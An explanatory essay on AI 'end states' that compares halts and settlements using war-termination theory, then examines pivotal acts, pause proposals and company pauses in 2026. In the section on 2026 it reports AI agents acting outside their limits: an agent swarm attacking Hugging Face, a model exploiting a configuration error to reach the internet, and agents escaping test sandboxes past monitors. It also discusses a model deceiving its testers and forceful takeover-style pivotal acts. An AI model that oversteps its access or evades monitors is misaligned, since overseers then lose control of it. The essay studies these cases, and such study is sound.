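# AI End States That Halt a Danger Without Settling It

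## What separates a halt from a settlement

An AI end state is the condition of the world that a plan for surviving advanced AI is meant to bring about, in which the worst danger is expected to have passed. Most such plans concern superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In some plans, one group disables every rival AI project. In others, governments pause development together, or one country gets so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. Still others would cap compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI. A cap can limit how many chips one party keeps together, or the size of a single training run, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations).

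Each of these plans brings something to a stop, which can be either a halt or a settlement. In a halt, the danger has stopped advancing, but its causes remain and someone could set it going again. In a settlement, the cause of the danger is gone, or the parties accept a procedure for deciding what follows. People who study war have worked on this difference for centuries, and their vocabulary is the best place to start.

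### Ceasefire, armistice and peace

UN DPPA's *Guidance on Mediation of Ceasefires* (2022), a handbook from the UN department that supports peace talks, notes that no definition of a ceasefire is universally accepted, and uses the word to cover truces, armistices and cessations of hostilities. It distinguishes preliminary ceasefires from definitive ones. A preliminary ceasefire reduces the violence and makes room for talks. A definitive ceasefire usually follows a successful political process, once the parties have agreed on everything else, and its active phase mostly ends with forces disarming or demobilising. In 2000, Ethiopia and Eritrea signed a preliminary ceasefire to freeze their conflict, and then in December a definitive one as part of the Algiers Agreement.

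Even a definitive ceasefire covers only security. According to PILPG's *Definitive Ceasefires*, a training sheet for peace negotiators, such a ceasefire is meant to end the fighting rather than suspend it, while a separate peace agreement resolves the underlying issues.

An armistice is more formal, and lawyers define its effect strictly. *The Nature and Scope of the Armistice Agreement* (Levie, 1956) defines a general armistice as an agreement that stops all hostilities, by all forces, for a set or an indefinite time. Such an armistice does not end the state of war, in law or in fact. The Romans already distinguished a truce (*indutiae*) from a treaty of peace (*foedus*). Under its own text, the Korean armistice of 1953 stays in force until a peaceful settlement "at a political level" replaces it. Three years later, Levie thought that settlement looked remote.

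Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795) offers a test for telling a halt from a settlement. Its first preliminary article says that a peace treaty is invalid, and only a truce, if the parties tacitly hold back grounds for a future war. Kant was thinking of states that are too exhausted to go on fighting and sign while saving their old claims for a better moment. A real peace, he wrote, destroys all the causes of future war, even those the parties do not know about.

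That standard is very high, but Kant did not think meeting it was enough. An honest treaty ends one war, but the states that sign it still have no court above them, so each remains the judge of its own case and can find a new pretext for war whenever it wants one. His remedy was a free federation of states that would end all wars. He gave it no power to compel its members, and he called it a surrogate for the civil order that citizens have within a state, which suggests that he knew how much he was relying on it.

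Kant therefore asks for both the removal of causes and a common way of deciding disputes. The definition of a settlement given above requires only one of the two, because knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI may never go away. Quarrels over property never go away either, but people live peacefully with these quarrels if they accept the courts that decide them.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists have shown that a deal can fail even between parties who are entirely candid with each other, whereas Kant blamed failed treaties on bad faith. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon set out to explain why two sides fight even though war destroys things, so some division of the spoils must exist that both would prefer to fighting. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which two parties prefer a deal to conflict but cannot trust each other to keep it once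 power or opportunity shifts. This can lead to war even if neither side is especially greedy and both understand each other's motives perfectly.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) provides a simple model, shown here with illustrative figures. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year, and one of them is growing stronger. That state would have a 30% chance of winning a war today, but a 70% chance from next year on. The winner takes all the income, which war permanently reduces to 80 a year.

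If they fight today, the declining state can expect 56 a year (70% of 80) and the rising state 24. A peaceful split of 60 to 40 in the declining state's favour is better for both. But next year the rising state can expect 56 from a war, so it will demand at least that much. The declining state, which by then can expect only 24 from fighting, will give way and keep 44 at most. Because it foresees this, it fights now for 56 rather than wait and get 44. Even a bribe of the whole 100 in the first year would leave the declining state worse off in total by the end of the fifth year than if it had fought.

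Powell's general condition, for states that care enough about the future, is that war follows when

shift in power × (1 − share destroyed by war) > share destroyed by war.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the right side is 0.2. When war destroys this much, the deal breaks down once the shift exceeds 25 percentage points. If the rising state's chances of winning had increased only to 50%, it could have expected 40 from a war, exactly what the deal already gave it, and the 60–40 split could have held. Speed matters as well as size because the condition applies to the shift between one round of bargaining and the next, so a slow rise to the same level need not end in war.

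As Fearon stresses, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects an attack later. *Perpetual Peace* does not cover this case, since the rising state in the example has reserved no grounds for a future war and might sincerely wish it could bind itself.

Fearon treats a sudden first-strike advantage as a related problem. He pictures two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated interaction often leads rivals to cooperate, but it doesn't help here because whoever is shot can't retaliate in the next round.

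*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. The reasoning is sound if AI shifts power as far and as fast as the model requires, which is a question about the technology rather than bargaining. Fearon's account of 1914 also gives reason for caution. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but he doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks it more likely that the fear increased their willingness to risk war.

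Fearon adds that a rising state can avoid this problem by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, and it may want to do so if that saves it from attack. European powers once did something like this when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. In the example, the rising state's promise to keep accepting 40 can't be relied on, but a verifiable limit on its rise would remove its reason to break the deal.

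### Two dangers that pull apart

AI end states are supposed to prevent more than war. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues from the research institute IAPS that compares nine such visions, names three severe risks: takeover by powerful misaligned AI systems (systems with goals that their makers did not intend), wars that grow out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. The wars would largely result from the other two risks, since states would fight to stop a project they thought uncontrollable or to avoid living under whoever completed it. The two basic dangers are therefore that people may lose control over AI, or that somebody may keep control of it and dominate everyone else.

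An end state can halt one danger and make another worse, so anyone who calls it safe has to say which danger it is safe from. Suppose a government builds a superintelligence that obeys it and uses it to shut down every other advanced AI project on Earth. That removes the risk that a careless competitor loses control of its system, but everyone else lives on that government's terms for as long as the superintelligence obeys. Now suppose five powers hold comparable systems and keep each other in check. None of them can dominate, but each has a reason to push ahead before its safety work is finished, and an accident could start in any of five places.

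The research organisation Convergence Analysis has tried to define the goal more carefully, borrowing a phrase from military planning. A theory of victory, in its usage, combines an endgame with a plausible strategy for reaching it, one specific enough to tell people what to do. The endgame has to provide existential security. That is a state in which existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster, is negligible either indefinitely or for "long enough that humanity can carefully plan its future". It discusses three candidates:

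- a moratorium, in which international coordination prevents AI development beyond some threshold
- an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or AI-enhanced agency with the power to enforce security on everyone
- defensive acceleration, in which the defensive uses of advanced AI stay permanently ahead of the offensive ones

A halt could satisfy the words "long enough". A moratorium that held for a century while people worked out what they wanted would meet the definition even if every cause of the danger were still in place, and Convergence Analysis expressly allows that humanity might one day lift it. Elsewhere in the same text, the standard is higher, and an endgame should have an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. Convergence Analysis holds that nuclear deterrence does not qualify, because it works only so far as the nuclear powers behave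 like rational agents.

Even a halt expected to last several hundred years could fail much sooner. If the yearly risk is constant, an arrangement with an expected time to failure of 500 years has about an 18% chance of breaking in its first century. Convergence Analysis itself argues that any risk above a negligible level makes catastrophe nearly certain given enough time. By that reasoning, a halt can only delay the danger, and its value depends on what people do before it fails.

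The Leviathan has the opposite problem. It might hold indefinitely, since an actor with transformative AI could presumably enforce a ban against actors without it. But Convergence Analysis warns that mistakes in building it might be impossible to correct. It also asks, without answering, how anyone would ensure that the enforcer represented humanity's collective interests. A Leviathan would end the danger of losing control to a rival's AI but make the danger of domination permanent. Existential security alone doesn't rule this out, so Convergence Analysis separately requires that an endgame keep humanity's options open.

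### The four questions

Definitions based on remaining risk leave out why an end state holds and who agreed to it. The following four-question test covers both. The questions are original to this reference but draw on the literature on how wars end.

- Cause: is the danger gone, or only stopped?
- Motive: does any party still gain by resuming?
- Capacity: does the ability to resume shrink or grow meanwhile?
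- Authority: is there an accepted procedure for breaches, for changes and for the end?

The question of cause comes from Kant's first article, and the question of authority comes from his complaint that every state judges its own case. The questions of motive and capacity come from Fearon and Powell. They describe a declining state that does not object to today's terms and fights only because of what its rival will be able to demand later.

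A simple ceasefire can serve as a test case. Two armies stop where they stand. Their written agreement gives a date, draws a line on the map, lists forbidden acts and sets up a joint commission to deal with incidents, but it leaves the disputed province to future talks.

The ceasefire leaves the cause of the war in place, because both sides still claim the province. The motive to resume fighting depends largely on which side thinks time favors it. The cost of standing guard can also be a motive. Kant observed that the expense of standing armies can make peace more oppressive than a short war, and so itself cause war. Powell reaches the same conclusion formally, showing that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate the threat.

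Whether a halt limits the parties' military capacity depends on how the agreement is drafted. UN DPPA warns that parties may exploit a preliminary ceasefire to strengthen their positions, and that where a ceasefire covers only one area, they may move or resupply troops outside it. Under the modern rule, as Levie states it, a belligerent may do anything during an armistice that the text does not expressly forbid, even if the enemy could have prevented it had the fighting continued, so an armistice that does not forbid new artillery in effect allows it.

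The ceasefire does somewhat better on authority, because the joint commission can deal with a stray shell. But the commission has no say over who gets the province, and an armistice of indefinite length generally lasts only until one side gives due notice to end it.

Few real cases are this clear. The difference between a halt and a settlement is one of degree, and an arrangement can move from one toward the other. The 45-day renewable truce that the parties to the Darfur conflict signed in 2004 is close to a pure halt. The Korean armistice, which has no end date, is closer to a settlement, and a definitive ceasefire with demobilised armies is closer still. Kant may have thought that states should approach perpetual peace, the most complete settlement, but could not attain it. The translator of *Toward Perpetual Peace* read him this way and so chose "toward" for the title. Some ceasefires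 now also have no obvious settlement ahead of them. Comprehensive peace agreements have become rarer, and Mason and Clayton, in *Mediation Perspectives*, leave open what sort of political process a ceasefire should connect to instead.

A halt has value even if it doesn't settle the danger. A ceasefire saves lives on the day it starts, and the governments of Ethiopia and Eritrea used the months after theirs to negotiate a fuller agreement. A halt in AI development could likewise give researchers time to learn how to control the systems, and governments time to decide who should have a say over them. It also leaves room to change course, unlike a badly made permanent order. The case for a halt is weaker if chips and methods accumulate during it, because whoever resumes can then move faster than before, and others have less time to respond.

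## Pivotal acts by a single actor

The fastest way to halt dangerous AI development would be for one group to stop everybody else. AI safety researchers call this a pivotal act, meaning an action, usually by one group with powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the term to a 2015 entry on the reference site Arbital. Raemon adds that it became common only after MIRI published a set of conversations in 2021, and that most people picked it up from context without reading the entry.

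### A deliberately narrow definition

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It calls the term "guarded", meaning that people should resist the temptation to stretch it. For example, a researcher with a grant for AI safety might write about driverless lorries and unemployment because she knows she can finish that paper. When someone objects that lorry drivers' jobs won't decide the fate of humanity, she replies that unemployment could slow growth, which could make countries more hostile, which could make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Almost anything is relevant by that standard. Arbital therefore excludes whatever is only one input among many, and its list of things that do not qualify includes curing cancer and making a billion dollars on the stock market.

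Arbital also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are catastrophic ones. Dealing 1% more slowly makes no real difference. A joker that kept any ace from ever appearing would make a huge difference, though not necessarily a good one. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal even though the dealing continued.

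The definition measures how far an act changes humanity's prospects, not whether it settles a danger, so a pivotal act need not stop anything. An act that does stop everything can still fail to be good. Arbital lists a world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technology as a borderline case, without explaining why.

### Why one forceful task

Yudkowsky makes his fullest argument for a pivotal act in his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and Yudkowsky expects it to go well beyond them. He argues that because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, weaker and weaker actors will become able to build a world-destroying AI. He supposes that five others will have this ability two years after the leader does. Even if all the powerful actors held back together,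 they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

In his view, a safe but weak AI is no help because it does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. While only one or a few groups have AGI, somebody has to prevent the competitors from building their own systems.

Stopping every other AI project takes a great deal of power. Yudkowsky denies that there are any "pivotal weak acts", meaning tasks that would stop all other projects but that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous. He argues that if such a task existed, people could probably do it already. They can't, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who would try to stop them. An AI that could overcome them would have to do things its operators could not have worked out themselves, and the same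 ability would let it do things they don't want. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its design actively prevents a meltdown.

Since weakness offers no protection, the remaining hope is to limit what the AI is for. According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if it did that and not certain other things. An AI with one task might need to know far less about human values than an AI in charge of the whole future. Yudkowsky would accept a system that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he expects current methods to kill everyone.

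The argument depends heavily on its assumptions about politics. Yudkowsky's intervals of six months and two years are guesses, and he assumes nobody will persuade or regulate all the competitors in time. If somebody did, an overwhelming AI would not be needed. He also says humanity is not on course to align such an AI (to make it reliably do what its operators intend), so *AGI Ruin* describes what a rescue would require without claiming that anyone could carry it out.

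### Burning the chips

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train and run advanced AI. Nanomachines built by an AGI would hunt down and destroy the chips worldwide. He says he does not advocate this, because the machines would have to operate in an extremely complicated environment, which would make them needlessly difficult to align. He uses the example to indicate roughly how much power an actual pivotal act would take, and calls it a mild overestimate. He also expected every workable pivotal act to be politically unacceptable, so he wanted an example he could disown.

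Even as a stand-in, the example of burning chips raises a problem, because people can make more. The factories, designs, engineers and published algorithms would remain. The nanomachines could destroy the factories too, but the factories' owners could rebuild. Suppose, for illustration, that rebuilding takes four years and that learning to make superintelligence safe takes twenty. One strike would provide only four of those years, so the operator would have to strike five times or leave the machines running to destroy each new chip as it appears. The later strikes would also be harder, since people would have learned to hide and scatter their hardware.

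Raemon complains that people use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades, which is not what the term is supposed to mean. A defender of the concept replies that a delay can count if a second plan needs only that much time, or if the delay can last as long as necessary. The defender puts the pivotal acts they have seen from Yudkowsky in the second group. But somebody has to keep enforcing an open-ended delay, so the single act requires a standing police force with the power to search every country for chips.

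### Buying time by uploading researchers

In another Arbital example, which involves no destruction, a limited AI builds a device for scanning human brains and running them as software. Its owners use it to upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal. At that speed, a century of thought takes less than four days. If the nearest competitor is six months behind, the researchers have about 5,000 years of their own time to solve the alignment problem. Experiments that need outside hardware would still take as long as before, so the advantage would be smaller for work that depends on large training runs.

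Arbital counts the upload as pivotal because it gives the researchers practically unlimited time to check their work, which they would not have in an equal race. The researchers might still fail, and Arbital acknowledges that the upload neither saves nor destroys the world.

It also does not stop any other project. If the researchers succeed, they will know how to build a safe superintelligence, but their competitors may still be building unsafe ones. The researchers could publish the method and hope that everyone adopts it, even those who would find it slow or expensive. Or they could build a superintelligence first and use it to stop the others, which again requires someone to enforce a ban.

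Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, has suggested a version with explicit enforcement, in which thousands of fast copies of the best human thinkers would track AGI progress around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. He prefers this to burning chips because it is more precise and avoids mass destruction of property. Whoever controlled the copies would also have every AI project on Earth under surveillance.

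### Who runs the enforcement

By default, the job of enforcing the ban would go to whichever group built AGI first. Its claim would rest on necessity, since otherwise everyone might die. But a passer-by who may break down a door to put out a fire is not entitled to move into the house. Similarly, a group that had burned the world's chips would need some further right to go on policing them. Arbital says that "in the nice case" an AI would prevent hostile superintelligences only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage, but it does not say who decides what is acceptable.

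It is also unclear how long the enforcement should last. It could continue until someone solves alignment, but the enforcers would probably be doing that research themselves and judging whether it had succeeded. A positive judgment would end their monopoly or let them build a superintelligence on their own terms. They might also be in more of a hurry than the plan allows for. Thomas Cederborg's *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024) warns that internal pressure may use up most of the time gained. For example, a leader who distrusted her likely successors might want to finish the work before she had to step down.

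### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers an AI company that plans to shut down all the others by force. It might hack into their systems and destroy their data, send tiny robots to destroy their hardware, run automated media campaigns against them, or threaten them. The company has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch predicts that such people will work badly with outsiders and eventually distrust one another. He also expects that once they have a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can shut them down or put up a defence.

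Competitors would hear about the plan, if only from staff who had changed jobs. They would fear for their property and possibly their lives, and would take more risks to get to AGI first. Critch does not test these predictions, but he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company with AGI should forcibly shut down the rest.

He accepts two of their premises, that AGI could cause human extinction and that some other project would probably build an unsafe one if the world let it, but he denies that they justify using force. A company approaching AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously, and those outsiders could then help regulate the technology.

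In a comment on Critch's post, one reader replied that people favour pivotal acts because they are much more pessimistic about persuading institutions, not because they have made a logical mistake. Telling them that this is the UN's job is no use, the reader argued, if they have no way to make the UN care. Another reader described the choice as a trade-off between technical advantage and political support, and said any realistic plan needs some of both. At the extremes, someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and a ruler of the whole world would need no technical advantage.

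Critch thinks humanity should have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AI companies planning to build and use them. Giving up such plans would reduce one source of fear, but competitors can also fear what a company is able to do, whatever it says about its intentions. A company close to AGI would have the same commitment problem as the rising state in Fearon's account of war.

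### Spreading the act over many institutions

Two months later, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He agrees with Yudkowsky that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe, and concludes that no single actor should attempt one. Humanity may still need a pivotal outcome, but many institutions could bring it about together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed the parts separately.

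Critch thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because nobody has to assemble a team willing to attack their neighbours. He does not predict that it will succeed, and he asks readers to assume that the immune system would work.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked how the people running the emitters would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked who would control any drones they used, and whether this "world global dictatorship" would stay friendly to its citizens. By his account, he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are.

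Other readers of Critch's second post raised more practical difficulties. An imprecise detector shuts down ordinary computers if it is quick to fire and misses rogue AIs if it is slow to fire. A precise detector needs constant updates to keep up with new AI, and each update gives an attacker another way in. One reader asked what a system based in the United States should do if it located a rogue AI in China or Russia. Even if the hardware were distributed, somebody would still have to decide whether to fire across the border.

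Bensinger welcomes the idea of pivotal processes but objects to Critch's use of "safer". He argues that even if a plan is less likely to cause a disaster, one may still be more likely to follow it. His example is American regulators who banned some COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from bad tests but caused much more harm by leaving people untested. He expects the first AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless some act or process prevents it, so every extra committee uses up time that a careful project needs. He also thinks it unwise to stigmatise pivotal acts if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need one.

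Alignment researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publicly disagreed. One wrote that most of the team would put a low probability on needing a pivotal act, meaning a discrete action by a small group that transforms the situation. They also disliked the idea for some of the reasons Critch gave.

Much of this disagreement is about how suddenly AI will become dangerous. If one invention suddenly gives its owner enormous power, there may be time for only one decisive response. If the power grows gradually, many partial measures could provide safety, as in a nuclear power station, where engineers layer defences so that one failure does not spread. A commenter under Raemon's post made that comparison after a defender of pivotal acts objected that general rules about complex systems cannot be used to foresee a real exception. The commenter agreed that a heroic act can sometimes avert a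 disaster, but thought that most safety comes from other kinds of work. Bensinger put the chance that a pivotal process will save the future at about 2–5%, and one of his opponents gave the same figure for pivotal acts, but neither had data to support it.

Under Powell's model of war, Critch's process has one clear advantage, which is that it can shift power slowly enough to avoid war. In the example given earlier, the limit was a shift of 25 percentage points in one round of bargaining. A pivotal act that takes its owner from an even chance of victory to certain victory shifts the odds by 50 points at once. A distributed process that eventually favoured one state just as much could spread the change over five rounds of 10 points each. But Bensinger worries that a process gradual enough to keep the peace may be too slow to stop the first dangerous AGI.

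The process Critch describes leads to a halt. The immune system shuts down rogue agents as they appear, but the knowledge and the reasons for building them remain. The halt would become a settlement if the states that built the system also agreed on who may order a shutdown, how to appeal, and how to change or end the system, and if the countries within range of the emitters accepted those rules. A process with many participants makes such an agreement more likely than a unilateral act, because each participant can refuse to install its part until it gets a say. Still, a government can consent to emitters on its territory without accepting anyone's authority to decide what AI development it may do next.

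### The four questions applied to a pivotal act

A pivotal act like burning the chips does not remove the cause of the danger, since people would still know how to build a catastrophic AI. Uploading researchers might remove part of the cause, if they found a reliable way to align superintelligence and everyone used it. That would address the danger of losing control but not the danger of domination.

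The act might well strengthen the motive to resume AI development. A government that had lost its data centres to a foreign company's machines would have a new grievance and good reason to rebuild in secret. The act also leaves the operator free to continue its own work. As the only group with advanced AI, the operator would have a decisive lead and a strong temptation to extend it.

The rivals' capacity falls sharply at first, then recovers as factories reopen. If Yudkowsky is right that better algorithms let ever weaker actors build AGI, the enforcers will have to search for smaller and smaller collections of chips, and the searches will become more intrusive the longer the ban lasts.

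The unilateral act has the weakest claim to authority, because the people it binds have not agreed to any procedure for handling mistakes, changing the rules or ending the ban. The operator could later hand enforcement over to an international body with published rules, but if the act had succeeded, nobody else would be strong enough to make the operator do so.

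## Pauses and the conditions for ending them

AI developers can also stop because they agree to or because a law requires it, without anyone destroying another developer's chips. A pause is a stop to some or all frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day), either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Its effect depends heavily on its exit condition, the stated fact or decision that would end it. Some proposals would end a pause on a set date, others would end it based on a test result or a broader judgment, and a few specify no end.

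### Ending on a date

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. They wanted the laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The leading laboratories carried on, and no government imposed a moratorium.

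The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a training pause of at least six months. A date is the easiest exit condition to apply because nobody has to judge whether it has passed. But the safety work may be unfinished when the date arrives, and training then resumes unless someone extends the pause. The words "at least" allowed for an extension, but the letter didn't say who would decide on one.

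In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 for another reason. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By September 2026, he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

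### Ending on a test result

A conditional pause starts when a particular model turns out to be dangerous and ends when its developer has dealt with the danger. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out such a scheme in five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
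2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only once the model reaches a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that the threshold for restarting could be stricter than the one for stopping. A model that had failed once would then have to pass harder and more varied tests. They leave it to others to define both thresholds, and describe four arrangements that differ in who decides when work may resume:

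- If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure.
- If the developers sign a contract, they decide together. That may breach antitrust law, and a developer could still break the contract and pay the penalty.
- If all of them hire the same auditor, the auditor decides.
- If the law requires pausing, a regulator decides.

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, although it is closest to current practice. They expect that companies whose models had not failed would want to restart before the company whose model had. Auditors also create problems if each developer hires a different one, because a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

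Sometimes nobody will be able to tell whether a model has become safe. Suppose a model fails a safety test because it deceives its testers, then passes after retraining. It may have become honest or better at deceiving. Alaga and Schuett accept that existing techniques may not be enough to make a model safe, and that whoever decides whether to end the pause will need discretion. Read strictly, their fifth step continues the pause until that person is satisfied, so passing the test is not enough to end it.

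Supporters of conditional pauses argue that stopping later, when models are stronger, gives safety researchers better material to work on. They also expect wider support, since most people accept that nobody should build a system known to be very dangerous, and companies would not have to give up anything they already do. A blanket ban, however, is easier to explain, harder to game, and does not fail if tests miss a dangerous capability. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though respondents did not have to agree on what counts as sufficient.

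OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a version of this in November 2026. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language report, they want to limit how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and raise that limit in steps. Before each step, a company would have to prove that it has reliable safeguards for the next level, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggests measuring intelligence by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI did not specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

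### Ending on a judgment, or not at all

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last at least until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the development will be safe and controllable. The ban would cover less than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, since companies could keep improving AI that falls short of superintelligence.

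The statement doesn't specify who decides whether either condition has been met. Scientists could disagree for decades about how much agreement makes a consensus. "The public" might mean the voters of the countries that build AI or everyone on Earth, and a poll might give a different answer from a referendum. If nobody can tell whether the conditions have been met, the ban stays in place. After a six-month pause, by contrast, work resumes unless somebody acts. Which default is better depends on whether one is more afraid of restarting by mistake or of never restarting.

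The second condition still adds something to safety tests, because the public could refuse to let a particular company or government have a superintelligence even if researchers knew how to control it.

Yudkowsky, who argued for pivotal acts, called in 2023 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. An indefinite moratorium need not be permanent, but whoever holds power later would decide when it ends. Some supporters of a moratorium want it to become a lasting restriction on every system that its makers can't rigorously show to be safe. Such a rule needs no end date, but it would have to be enforced permanently, and treaty proposals such as MIRI's are meant to provide that enforcement.

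### What companies did in 2026

The pauses companies made in 2026 were much smaller than any of these proposals. They followed a summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, repeatedly acted outside their limits. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

On August 18, OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI had found that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release. This stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI restarted that run on its own authority after introducing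 new safety practices.

OpenAI paused more of its work in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses in which they operated tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their isolated environments. Some reached the live internet, and the company repaired the flaws they had found.

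OpenAI therefore based its restart on a test that it had designed and run itself, and it had also set the standard for passing. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a fairly low bar. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates OpenAI's statement about the restart to October 23, three weeks after the event. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

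In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had slowed some work after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training environments. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test environments. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave each reassigned team security criteria to meet. These criteria are proper exit conditions, although Anthropic both wrote them and judged whether its teams had met them.

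Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such slowdowns were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic announced its next pause on November 30, without an incident to prompt it. The company said it had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. He calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies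 are rarely more than a few months apart.

UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that he would extend the delay if the security work had not gone well enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for part of the lost time.

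*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. The article still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Evaluators working inside the company could check the dates for everyone else. Anthropic has begun to let such evaluators in, but they would also need the authority to publish what they find.

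These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work within days and restart it within weeks. No outsider had to approve a restart, and none of the pauses bound a competitor. They are poor evidence of how long a government's pause would last, because a company loses money every week it waits and a regulator doesn't.

### Calls to slow the whole field

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not say when anyone should use those tools to slow development.

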